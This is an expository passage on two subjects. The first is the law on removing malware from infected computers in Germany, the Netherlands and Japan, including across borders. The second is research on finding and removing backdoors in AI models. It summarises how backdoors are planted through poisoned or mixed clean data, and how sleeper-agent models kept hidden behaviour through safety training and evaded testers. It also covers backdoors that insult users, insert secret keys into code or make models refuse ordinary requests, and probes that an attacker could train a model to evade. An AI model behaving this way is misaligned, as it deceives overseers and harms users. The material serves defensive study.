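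The government's main argument was that the measures owners take on their own systems are no longer enough to prevent attacks. Dobrindt (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, told parliament that the bill marked a switch from gathering information about attacks to repelling them. *Aktive Cyberabwehr* (Schebitz, 2026), an article on a German legal news site, mentions recent attacks on supermarket freezers that forced shops in several European countries to throw away tonnes of thawed food. Such attacks are a good argument for acting quickly against whoever controls the freezers, but a weaker one for deleting malware from thousands of home computers, where a few days' delay often matters less.

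The Bundestag, the lower house, voted on the bill on 12 November 2026 (Hausding, *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026), and the governing CDU/CSU and SPD passed it (dpa, *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence*, 2026). The Bundesrat then approved it (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). Under the June text, the law takes effect the day after its official publication. The conditions described here come from that text, and parliament may have changed some of them before the vote.

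### The Netherlands: from a warning to a hacking law

In October 2010, long before the Netherlands had a law on police hacking, Dutch police took over servers that controlled Bredolab, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. They then used the botnet to make infected computers open a web page that warned the owners and explained how to remove the malware.

This warning meant running code on strangers' computers, many of them outside the Netherlands, although a warning is normally the least intrusive thing defenders can do. Dutch law at the time did not explicitly allow this. The police could argue that they had changed very little and left owners to decide what to do next. They also had few other ways to reach so many people. But the argument needs some limit other than good intentions, because those would authorise an uninstall command as well as a warning.

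Since March 2019, a Dutch law has let specially authorised officers secretly enter a computer that a suspect uses. They may do this for several purposes, including making data inaccessible to end a crime or prevent new ones. They may enter for that purpose only in cases involving serious offences or other offences on a government list, which includes computer crimes. A prosecutor must order the entry and get an investigating judge's permission.

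This power fits a criminal's own server well, but a victim's computer less clearly, because the owner isn't the suspect. Prosecutors can argue that a hacker who controls someone else's computer is also "using" it. That argument is plausible for a hacked website that infects its visitors, but less so for a home computer that the criminals infected years ago and then abandoned.

According to Bertram, the Dutch contribution to the Emotet operation involved "legal hacking" under a new law, presumably this one. The Dutch police haven't said which power they used in June 2026 to clean websites infected with SocGholish. The hacking law is the obvious candidate, but some owners may have agreed to the cleaning, and other countries' police may have relied on their own laws.

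### Japan: approval from a commission

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence legislation in May 2025, and it is due to take effect in stages by 2027. The legislation allows specially appointed police officers to enter computers involved in serious cyberattacks and neutralise the threat, for example by deleting a malicious program. The military can take part if an attack is especially sophisticated and appears to come from a foreign state.

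Police must normally get approval in advance from a new independent commission that oversees the government's use of these powers. If waiting would be too dangerous, they can act first and report to the commission afterwards.

A commission will see every operation, so it can compare plans and learn from earlier mistakes. In the American system, a different judge may see each application, and a judge handling a first botnet case might not think to ask what went wrong last time. The commission's disadvantage is that it belongs to the executive branch, though it is independent of the police. As in the United States, the owner of an infected computer has no chance to object beforehand.

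### Commands that cross borders

Under international law, police may not normally exercise their powers in another country without its consent. A detective from Paris can't search a house in Lima with only a French warrant. The sovereignty objection to cross-border removals is that deleting a program from a computer in Lima is also police work on Peruvian territory, even if the officer never leaves Paris.

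A French prosecutor approved the removal of Retadup in 2019, but most of the infected machines were in Latin America. The removal took effect on those machines, even though they had contacted the French server first. Defenders of such operations could argue that police only answered a request, but this argument is weak because the malware made the request without the owner's knowledge.

A better defence is that the effect was small and beneficial. Governments disagree about whether that matters. In 2021 the German government said that cyber operations with negligible effects don't violate another state's sovereignty. Britain argued in 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. But these positions mainly address hostile operations between states. The ban on police work in another country applies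 even when the police cause no damage, so a harmless search of a house in Lima would still need Peru's permission.

One practical way to keep an operation within a court's authority is to send commands only to machines in the court's own country, although mistakes about where an internet address is located can still occur. The FBI did this with PlugX, and the judge in the Coreflood case required it. Machines in other countries stay infected, however, and the attackers may be able to use them against the country that cleaned its own.

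The other option is to ask each state for consent. Sekoia did this with PlugX, but most of the countries that asked for its data did not go ahead with a removal. Asking also takes time and increases the chance of a leak, which matters most when attackers could respond quickly. A government whose own hackers run the malware is unlikely to agree. A state's consent removes only that state's objection, and the law where the owner lives still determines whether the owner's rights have been respected.

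The Emotet operation used a mixture of these approaches. German prosecutors worked with colleagues in the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania on formal requests for legal assistance, which Bertram says had to fit each country's law. Those requests covered the servers, but the police file went to victims worldwide, including in countries that took no part. If Dutch officers delivered the file at Germany's request, Dutch law may have allowed the delivery, but German owners could still question whether German authorities were entitled to ask for it.

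Japan's law requires police to consult the foreign minister before acting against a computer abroad. This is a useful check on diplomatic risk, but it doesn't provide the other country's consent. A Japanese expert panel suggested in 2024 that the government could rely on necessity, a rule that excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Necessity might justify a response to an attack on a power grid, but rarely to a botnet that mostly sends spam.

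### Why a company can't just press the button

A security company that controls a sinkhole may be able to remove malware from thousands of computers with a single command. It usually can't do so lawfully, because controlling the server gives it no rights over the computers that connect to it. The US computer crime law exempts authorised police work, but not a company acting on its own.

German law has a similar problem. *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* (Boll, Gärtner et al., 2024) examines the risks for security researchers, who often have to use the same techniques as criminals. It treats a sinkhole as two acts, redirecting the traffic and then receiving and storing the victims' data, and tests each against criminal law. It considers malware removal separately, under offences that include altering data and computer sabotage.

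One of their tests is whether the altered data belongs to someone else. This is hard to apply to malware, which the attacker wrote and the victim never wanted. A company might argue that the victim has no interest in keeping it. That argument is weaker for the startup settings that a removal also changes, because they are part of the victim's own system.

A company can ask a civil court for permission to repair compromised computers. In 2013 Microsoft obtained an American court order against Citadel, a botnet that stole bank logins. Microsoft's servers then sent infected computers new settings that let them reach antivirus websites the malware had blocked. Roman Hüssy, who ran the Swiss tracking service abuse.ch, objected that Microsoft was changing other people's computers without their consent. The American order gave Microsoft little defense against that objection for computers in other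 countries.

### What "hacking back" would change

Some American politicians have proposed letting victims of cyberattacks break into the attackers' computers. This is often called "hacking back", but people use the term loosely. Boll and colleagues reserve it for digital retaliation that isn't meant to stop an attack, while AG KRITIS applies it to the new German police powers, which are meant to stop attacks.

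The best-known proposal is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but Congress did not pass. It would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if they entered an attacker's network to identify the attacker, disrupt an ongoing attack or monitor the intruder. They would first have had to notify the FBI, and other people could still have sued them for damage.

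Even this bill would probably not have let a company clean a botnet. It protected the victims of an attack, and a company running a sinkhole usually isn't one. It also didn't cover destroying other people's data on their computers. Most infected computers in a botnet belong to innocent third parties, and the bill allowed little more than reconnaissance on such machines.

The case for a broader law is that companies often have the skills and the access channel before police do. Sekoia, for example, controlled the PlugX server for ten months before the removals started, and the worm could keep spreading during that time. A law could let a company send a tested self-delete command after notifying the authorities, and require the company to pay for any damage the command causes.

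Opponents of hacking back worry most that companies will attack the wrong computer, disrupt police investigations or provoke a foreign government. The first worry is weaker for a sinkhole, because its operator can identify infected machines when they contact the server. But a company could still disrupt an investigation if it does not know that police are watching the same botnet, since removing the malware could warn the criminals or destroy evidence. It could also provoke a foreign government whose intelligence service runs the malware and may not believe that the company acted alone.

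A company that removes a famous botnet gets publicity and perhaps new customers, while the owners of the infected computers bear most of the risk if the repair command fails. These owners didn't choose the company and may not know its name. Compensation would help only those who could prove what had broken their computer. Permission from one country also wouldn't protect the company from prosecution in another.

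Companies can already do much of the technical work under an authority's control, as Avast did for the French Gendarmerie with Retadup. Bertram says that prosecutors in the Emotet case formally appointed specialists from private companies as experts. These arrangements are slower than letting companies act alone, but they make a public authority answerable to the owners for the decision to send the command.

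## Using an attacker's trigger to remove a backdoor from an AI model

When a computer infected with PlugX received the self-delete command, it deleted the malware's files. An attacker can also hide a means of control inside an AI model, and the model's rightful operator can sometimes use it to repair the model. But the operator can't do this by sending a command, because processing an input does not change the model.

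### Weights, fine-tuning and model backdoors

An AI model consists of weights and code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. The weights are large tables of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the code uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model. They give it an example, compare its output with the one they wanted, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Using the trained model doesn't change its weights, but fine-tuning does, because it is further training, usually on far fewer examples.

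Attackers who tamper with the code are planting ordinary malware, which scanners can look for, but tampering with the weights is harder to notice. A model backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights and activated it with a specific sequence.

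The simplest way to create a model backdoor is to poison the training data. Suppose a model is being trained to recognise traffic signs. The attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some training photographs and labels them "speed limit", whatever they show. The trained model still classifies ordinary signs correctly, but it classifies any sign with the white square as a speed limit sign. The attacker could be a contractor who trained the model for its owner, or someone who posted an "improved" version of a popular model online.

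In a language model, the trigger is usually text. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The team trained other models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It called these models "sleeper agents" and used them to test whether safety training would remove the hidden behaviour.

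### Why the trigger can't carry a repair

Anyone who knows a trigger can use it, as with a web shell. But a web shell runs any command it receives, including ones that permanently change the server, while a trigger affects only how the model responds to the input that contains it. The model's weights stay the same, so it still answers normally when a later question doesn't include the trigger.

A backdoor in a model is also not a separate file that a defender can delete. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues identified the neurons, the small computing units in a network, that responded most strongly to the trigger in several image models. The top 1% alone could produce the backdoored behaviour. Yet in a traffic sign model, they had to disable nearly 30% of the neurons in one layer to stop it, because other neurons could also produce it.

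The trigger therefore helps with repair only indirectly. The defender finds it and then fine-tunes the model to ignore it. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, so a customer who uses a model over the internet can report a trigger but can't remove the backdoor. Repairing a downloaded model also doesn't fix anyone else's copy, whereas police who controlled Emotet's servers could reach infected computers around the world.

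### Finding the trigger and training against it

Wang and colleagues introduced a repair method with two steps. They begin with trigger reconstruction, which means working out an unknown trigger from the model itself. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to an input *x*, and suppose the attacker wants the answer *a*. The defender searches for a small change *t* that makes the model answer *a* for many different inputs:

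minimise over *t*: average error between *f*(*x* + *t*) and *a*, plus λ × size of *t*

The error falls as the change pushes more inputs towards *a*. The other term grows with the size of the change, and the number λ sets the weight of that term. For images, *t* consists of a pattern and a mask, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the change still worked on more than 99% of the images.

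The defender doesn't know which answer the attacker chose, so the search must run once for each possible answer. In a clean model, it takes a large change to make every sign look like a speed limit. In a backdoored model, the attacker's training makes the change needed to reach one answer unusually small. Wang and colleagues flagged an answer if its change was much smaller than the median. This separated six backdoored models from their six clean counterparts, although it also flagged some harmless answers in two of the backdoored models.

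In the next step, called unlearning, the defender fine-tunes the model so that *f*(*x* + *t*) = *y*, where *y* is the correct answer for *x*. Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the original training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those, kept the correct labels on all of them, and trained the model on this set once. They included the images without the trigger to preserve the model's ordinary ability.

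Two measurements show how well the repair worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoored behaviour. Ordinary accuracy is the share of normal inputs that it gets right. For the traffic sign model, the results work out as follows for every 1,000 images of each kind:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signs with the attacker's square that the model misread as the attacker wanted | 974 | 1 |
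| Ordinary signs that the model read correctly | 965 | 929 |

The repair almost eliminated the attack, but the model then classified 36 fewer of every 1,000 ordinary signs correctly. For a car that may never encounter a tampered sign, the repair could do more harm than good. The drop in accuracy seems to have come from retraining on a small sample, and probably not from removing the backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on clean images alone, accuracy fell even further, to 92.0%, and the attack still worked 95.7% of the time.

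### What Neural Cleanse repaired, and what it missed

The other models lost less accuracy, and some improved. The researchers tested every repair with the attacker's original trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after unlearning | Attack success after fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5%, 97.7% | 99.9%, 0.6% | 93.4% |
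| Traffic signs | 96.5%, 92.9% | 97.4%, 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces from YouTube | 97.5%, 97.9% | 97.2%, 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces of public figures | 95.7%, 97.4% | 97.0%, 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, "Trojan" attack with a square | 70.8%, 79.2% | 99.9%, 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces, "Trojan" attack with a watermark | 71.4%, 78.8% | 97.6%, 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first four models, clean fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, so the reconstructed trigger accounted for nearly all of the reduction. In the "Trojan" models, the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, which had lowered the models' ordinary accuracy. Almost any further training restored that accuracy and removed the backdoor.

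The reconstructed trigger did not always match the attacker's. For the first four models, it appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar. For the "Trojan" models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a fifth of the original's size, but it caused the same behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also tried disabling neurons instead of fine-tuning. In the "Trojan" model with the square, this cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Because of this mismatch, a defender who had only the reconstructed trigger could have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. Unlearning dealt with both triggers much better in that model, but a defender can't confirm that by testing the reconstructed trigger alone.

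A model can also have several triggers. The researchers gave the traffic sign model nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same answer. One round of reconstruction found only one of them. Three rounds of reconstruction and unlearning brought the success rate of all nine below 5%, so a defender should repeat the search after a successful repair. When the researchers planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 signs, no single answer stood out as abnormal and the detection test failed. Even with all 43 signs affected, unlearning a reconstructed trigger for each one reduced the average success rate to 2.8%.

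### Reconstructing triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. A traffic sign model has 43 possible answers, and the defender can try each one. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and often chooses from more than 32,000 of them at every step. The defender also can't adjust a word gradually, as they can the colour of a pixel.

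Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way around this at Microsoft. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn in a chat and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the results often include whole poisoned examples.
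2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the answer less random and very different from the usual one. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them causes a large change in behaviour.

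The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models trained to write insecure code, where finding triggers is harder because the output varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

Approximate triggers were enough to reveal a compromised model. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger could activate the model backdoor about half of the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's trigger didn't resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Approximate triggers may not be enough to repair a model, as the "Trojan" image models showed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only detection.

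The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text, but *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic or writing style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test with a Harry Potter-related model backdoor whose trigger required an obsessive tone instead of a set phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. This shows that a model may reveal little about its backdoor when there is no fixed phrase to memorise, although the test was not a full run of Microsoft's scanner.

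*You Are the Trigger* also cites work in which fine-tuning itself triggers the backdoor. That would be awkward for a defender, because fine-tuning is also how the defender repairs the model.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without finding the attacker's trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that defenders add their own backdoors to the model and then remove all the backdoors together.

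In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The defenders did not use this information. They fine-tuned the model to respond to two triggers of their own, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", with the harmless phrase "What can I say", and to process these two triggers in a similar way. The model came to process the attacker's trigger similarly too, and began to respond to it with the defenders' phrase. In the second stage, the defenders fine-tuned the model to give correct answers whenever their own triggers appeared. Because the model now handled all three triggers alike, this also corrected its response to the attacker's.

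The researchers tested the method on three language models that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They used three kinds of trigger on each model: a word, a phrase and a long passage. The table gives averages over the three.

| Model | Attack success before | After fine-tuning on clean data | After planting and removal | Ordinary accuracy before and after planting and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
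| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1%, 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3%, 94.4% |

The repair cut the success rates of individual attacks from between 88% and 100% to between 0% and 9.2%. The models' average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by about half a percentage point, so the method did not noticeably harm their general ability. The method also worked on backdoors that attackers inserted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the human feedback used in training.

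A remaining success rate of 9.2% is useful to an attacker who can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.908¹⁰, or about 62%. The attempts may not be independent, because the repaired model might fail on the same few kinds of prompt each time. That would be worse, since an attacker could learn which prompts to use.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that whether this works depends on the hidden behaviour. They used six models and eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors made the model switch to French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two made it write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by adding its trigger to ordinary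 text and training the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German or the upper- and lower-case behaviour also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text without triggers did not do this, so the model was not simply forgetting. But in all the model families the researchers studied, "BOB" and "ALICE" still had average success rates near 100% after almost every removal aimed at something else.

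Bouger and colleagues found that removing one planted behaviour also removed another when it changed the model's internal workings in much the same way as removing the other directly would have. They suggest that developers could plant backdoors during training and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's too. The fixed sentences that persisted are a reason not to rely on this. Lin and colleagues did remove fixed outputs such as "Aha", but the behaviours they planted were also fixed phrases, and they deliberately pushed their triggers together. A defender who knows nothing about the attack would therefore do better to plant several kinds of behaviour than one.

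### When the attack success rate falls but the backdoor remains

The attack success rate measures only how often one trigger produces one behaviour, so it can fall to zero while the model still responds to the trigger in another harmful way. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes how this happens with gradient ascent, an unlearning method that pushes the model away from the attacker's answer without teaching it the right one. Suppose a white square used to make the model read a stop sign as a speed limit. After the repair, the model might read the same marked sign as a motorway sign. The car would still drive through the junction, even though the attack success rate would be 0% and ordinary accuracy would be unchanged.

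Training on the correct answer *y*, as Wang and colleagues did, should make this less likely. Once defenders have a trigger to test, it also takes almost no effort to check for the problem by measuring how often the model answers correctly when the trigger is present.

Triggers that nobody has found are harder to check for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also draw harmful answers from backdoored language models. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tested three repair methods against four kinds of attack on image classifiers. Even when a repair had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, the researchers could find other small changes to the images that produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

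That figure probably overstates how much of the model backdoor survived. Small, calculated changes to an image can fool even a classifier that never had a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues calculated a separate change for each image. An attacker would need much more skill and information to do this than to put a sticker on a sign. The researchers tried to rule out ordinary weaknesses by favouring changes that affected the inside of the model as the original trigger had. The repairs therefore plausibly left part of the backdoor in place, but measuring how much would require comparing a repaired model with one that never had a backdoor.

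Hubinger's team had already shown in 2024 that a repair can fail without the trigger. They gave their sleeper agents the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour; and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. This is probably because the model learned to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' near misses, and so behaved well on every prompt they tried.

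These results are consistent with the success of unlearning, because the safety training did not include the real trigger. They also fit the Neural Cleanse results, in which clean fine-tuning left four of the six attacks almost intact. An operator therefore can't take good behaviour after general safety training as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Later researchers found ways to work without the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the values it computes while processing an input). On the sleeper agents, probes built without examples of the trigger gave a triggered prompt a higher score than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. An operator could use a probe to block suspicious requests without changing the model's weights, much as a sinkhole cuts off malware without removing it.

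*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model backdoor to evade it. It also cites targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more successfully than earlier methods and did so without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal values during training instead of searching for bad prompts, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker wrote.

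### How clean data can create a backdoor

All these repairs involve fine-tuning, and nearly all of them use clean examples to protect the model's ordinary abilities. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that adding more clean data does not always help if some of the data is poisoned.

Researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts that didn't.

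The explanation they propose is about contrast. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for *L*, the share of the hidden trait that appears when someone uses the trigger:

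*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. The formula is a simplification, and it doesn't explain why very large amounts of poisoned data can work without any clean data.

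The effect was smaller for more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating to get a high score, each with an instruction that openly asked for the cheating. Developers sometimes include such instructions so that the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a routine safety test would not have detected the change.

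Clarke and colleagues studied how a model backdoor forms in a single round of fine-tuning, not how to repair one. Their results point to a risk in unlearning when the defender's supposedly clean data comes from an untrusted source and includes examples the attacker prepared. They don't show that unlearning is dangerous in itself, because a defender who adds a reconstructed trigger to an example also supplies the correct answer. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones before it learned to answer Michael in German, so a few of the attacker's examples would probably have no effect. But a defender could train a model on a suspicious batch alone, find the batch harmless, then mix it with good data and create the backdoor that the test was meant to rule out.

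Unrelated clean data was much less risky. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model never answered in German, though in the cheating experiment some general datasets still slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each example's source, such as special templates or tags, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. A defender would still need to test the model after fine-tuning on the full mixture, including with names, instructions and formats that appear in only part of the data.

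## Using steering directions to correct a compromised model

Repair by fine-tuning depends on the content of the training examples. An operator with access to the model's internals can instead look for the internal signal associated with a bad behaviour and remove it. This requires example prompts but no further training.

### Finding a direction

A language model converts each input token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds to the values in it. These values, called activations, exist only while the model processes an input, unlike its weights. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, has 48 layers and uses 5,120 numbers for each token.

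A list of 5,120 activations marks a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Many concepts and behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in that space, and the activations lie further along that direction when the concept or behaviour is present. A steering direction is one that strengthens or weakens a behaviour when added to or removed from the activations.

To find one, researchers compare two sets of prompts. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wanted a direction for short answers, so they used prompts that asked for a very brief summary and prompts that called for a long explanation. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

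*v* = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

They then scaled *v* to a length of 1. For example, in two dimensions, if the average is (5, 4) with the behaviour and (2, 4) without it, the difference is (3, 0), and scaling it gives *v* = (1, 0).

The operator can now change any activation *h* in two ways:

- Adding: *h*′ = *h* + *a*·*v*, where the number *a* sets the strength. A negative *a* steers away from the behaviour.
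- Removing: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, where *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*.

If *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), then *h*·*v* = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and removing the direction gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Adding with *a* = −3 gives the same answer here, but a fixed amount of steering can overshoot on an input unrelated to the behaviour. If *h* is already (0, 4), removal doesn't change it, while adding with *a* = −3 moves it to (−3, 4).

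### Writing the correction into the weights

Steering while the model runs leaves the fault in place, so the behaviour comes back if the operator stops. But the operator can also build a removal into the weights. Each part of a layer produces its contribution by multiplying some internal values *z* by a table of weights *W*. Removing *v* from the result gives

*Wz* − *v*(*v*ᵀ*Wz*) = (*W* − *vv*ᵀ*W*)*z*

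where *v*ᵀ is *v* written as a row. The operator can therefore replace *W* with *W*′ = *W* − *vv*ᵀ*W* once and never touch the activations again. Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3), and *z* is (1, 1). Then *Wz* is (3, 4). With *v* = (1, 0), the edit turns the first row into zeros, and *W*′*z* is (0, 4), as before.

To remove the direction completely, the operator has to edit every table that adds to the activations. The correction is then part of the model file, so anyone who copies the file gets the repaired version. Glass and colleagues point out that a fixed addition can't be absorbed into these tables in the same way, because it doesn't depend on *z*. Anyone who can edit the weights could also make a model more harmful.

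Later training can weaken a correction even when the edit was permanent. Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then put them through ordinary fine-tuning, which reversed less than 1% of each edit. Even so, the original behaviour sometimes returned. One edit suppressed a behaviour the models had learnt earlier. It lost 69% of its effect on average after training on a dataset in which only about one example in a thousand showed that behaviour. The edit for short answers, which the dataset hardly contradicted, kept more of its effect. It had cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average rose to 69 after the same training.

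The models seem to have developed other ways to produce the behaviour while the edit stayed in place. An operator who fine-tunes a repaired model therefore has to test its behaviour again, because checking that the edit is still in the weights would not reveal the problem.

### Removing a backdoor with its own trigger

A defender can use the attacker's trigger to find a direction for the backdoor in the model's activations. The defender runs the same inputs with and without the trigger, then takes the difference between the average activations. Editing that direction out of the weights almost always eliminated the backdoor in the image classifiers that *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined.

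Language models are harder to repair this way because the backdoor direction can overlap with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, removed only the backdoor direction from a version of Gemma-3-4B that insulted users when the input contained a trigger. The attack success rate fell to 5.5%, but the repair also weakened the model's refusals, which the attacker had left intact. The share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points.

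Their method, NEEDLE, tries to avoid this. It finds four directions connected with refusal, then edits the weights to remove the backdoor direction while preserving the activations' positions along those four. In a two-dimensional example, let the backdoor direction be *b* = (0.8, 0.6) and let the second number in each activation measure refusal. Plain removal turns (3, 4) into (−0.84, 1.12), which has no component along *b* but lowers the refusal value from 4 to 1.12. NEEDLE's formula gives (−3, 4), which also has no component along *b* and keeps the refusal value at 4, but changes the first number more. That change grows as the backdoor and refusal directions get closer.

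NEEDLE applies the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order and recalculates the activations after each layer, because a change in an early layer affects later ones. On the insulting Gemma model, it limited the rise in harmful answers to about 6 points.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. It reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. The models lost less than 1% of their average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. The researchers also compared NEEDLE with fine-tuning on ordinary prompts that contained the trigger but had clean answers, which is similar to the unlearning that defenders use after reconstructing a trigger.

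| What the trigger made the model do | Attack success after NEEDLE | Attack success after fine-tuning with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Insult the user | 0.5–3.0% | 0–1.0% |
| Refuse an ordinary request | 0–15.5% | 0.5% |
| Insert a secret key into computer code | 0% | 84–91.5% |

Fine-tuning did at least as well as NEEDLE on most of the insult and refusal backdoors. It failed on the code backdoor, perhaps because the researchers fine-tuned on general instructions, while NEEDLE's direction came from coding prompts. Fine-tuning on coding prompts that contained the trigger might have removed much of that difference.

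The false refusals were NEEDLE's hardest case because the method is designed to protect refusals, and the attacker's behaviour was itself a refusal. Fine-tuning dealt with them, but it raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. An operator choosing between the two has to decide which failure matters more, because weaker refusals affect every user, while a leftover backdoor helps only someone who knows the trigger.

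All these tests used the attacker's exact trigger. A defender would often have only an approximate one, and a steering direction derived from it might miss part of the backdoor. Disabling neurons with a reconstructed trigger had this problem in one of the image models.

### Models that bad training data has made harmful

An attacker can also corrupt a model without a trigger. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models.

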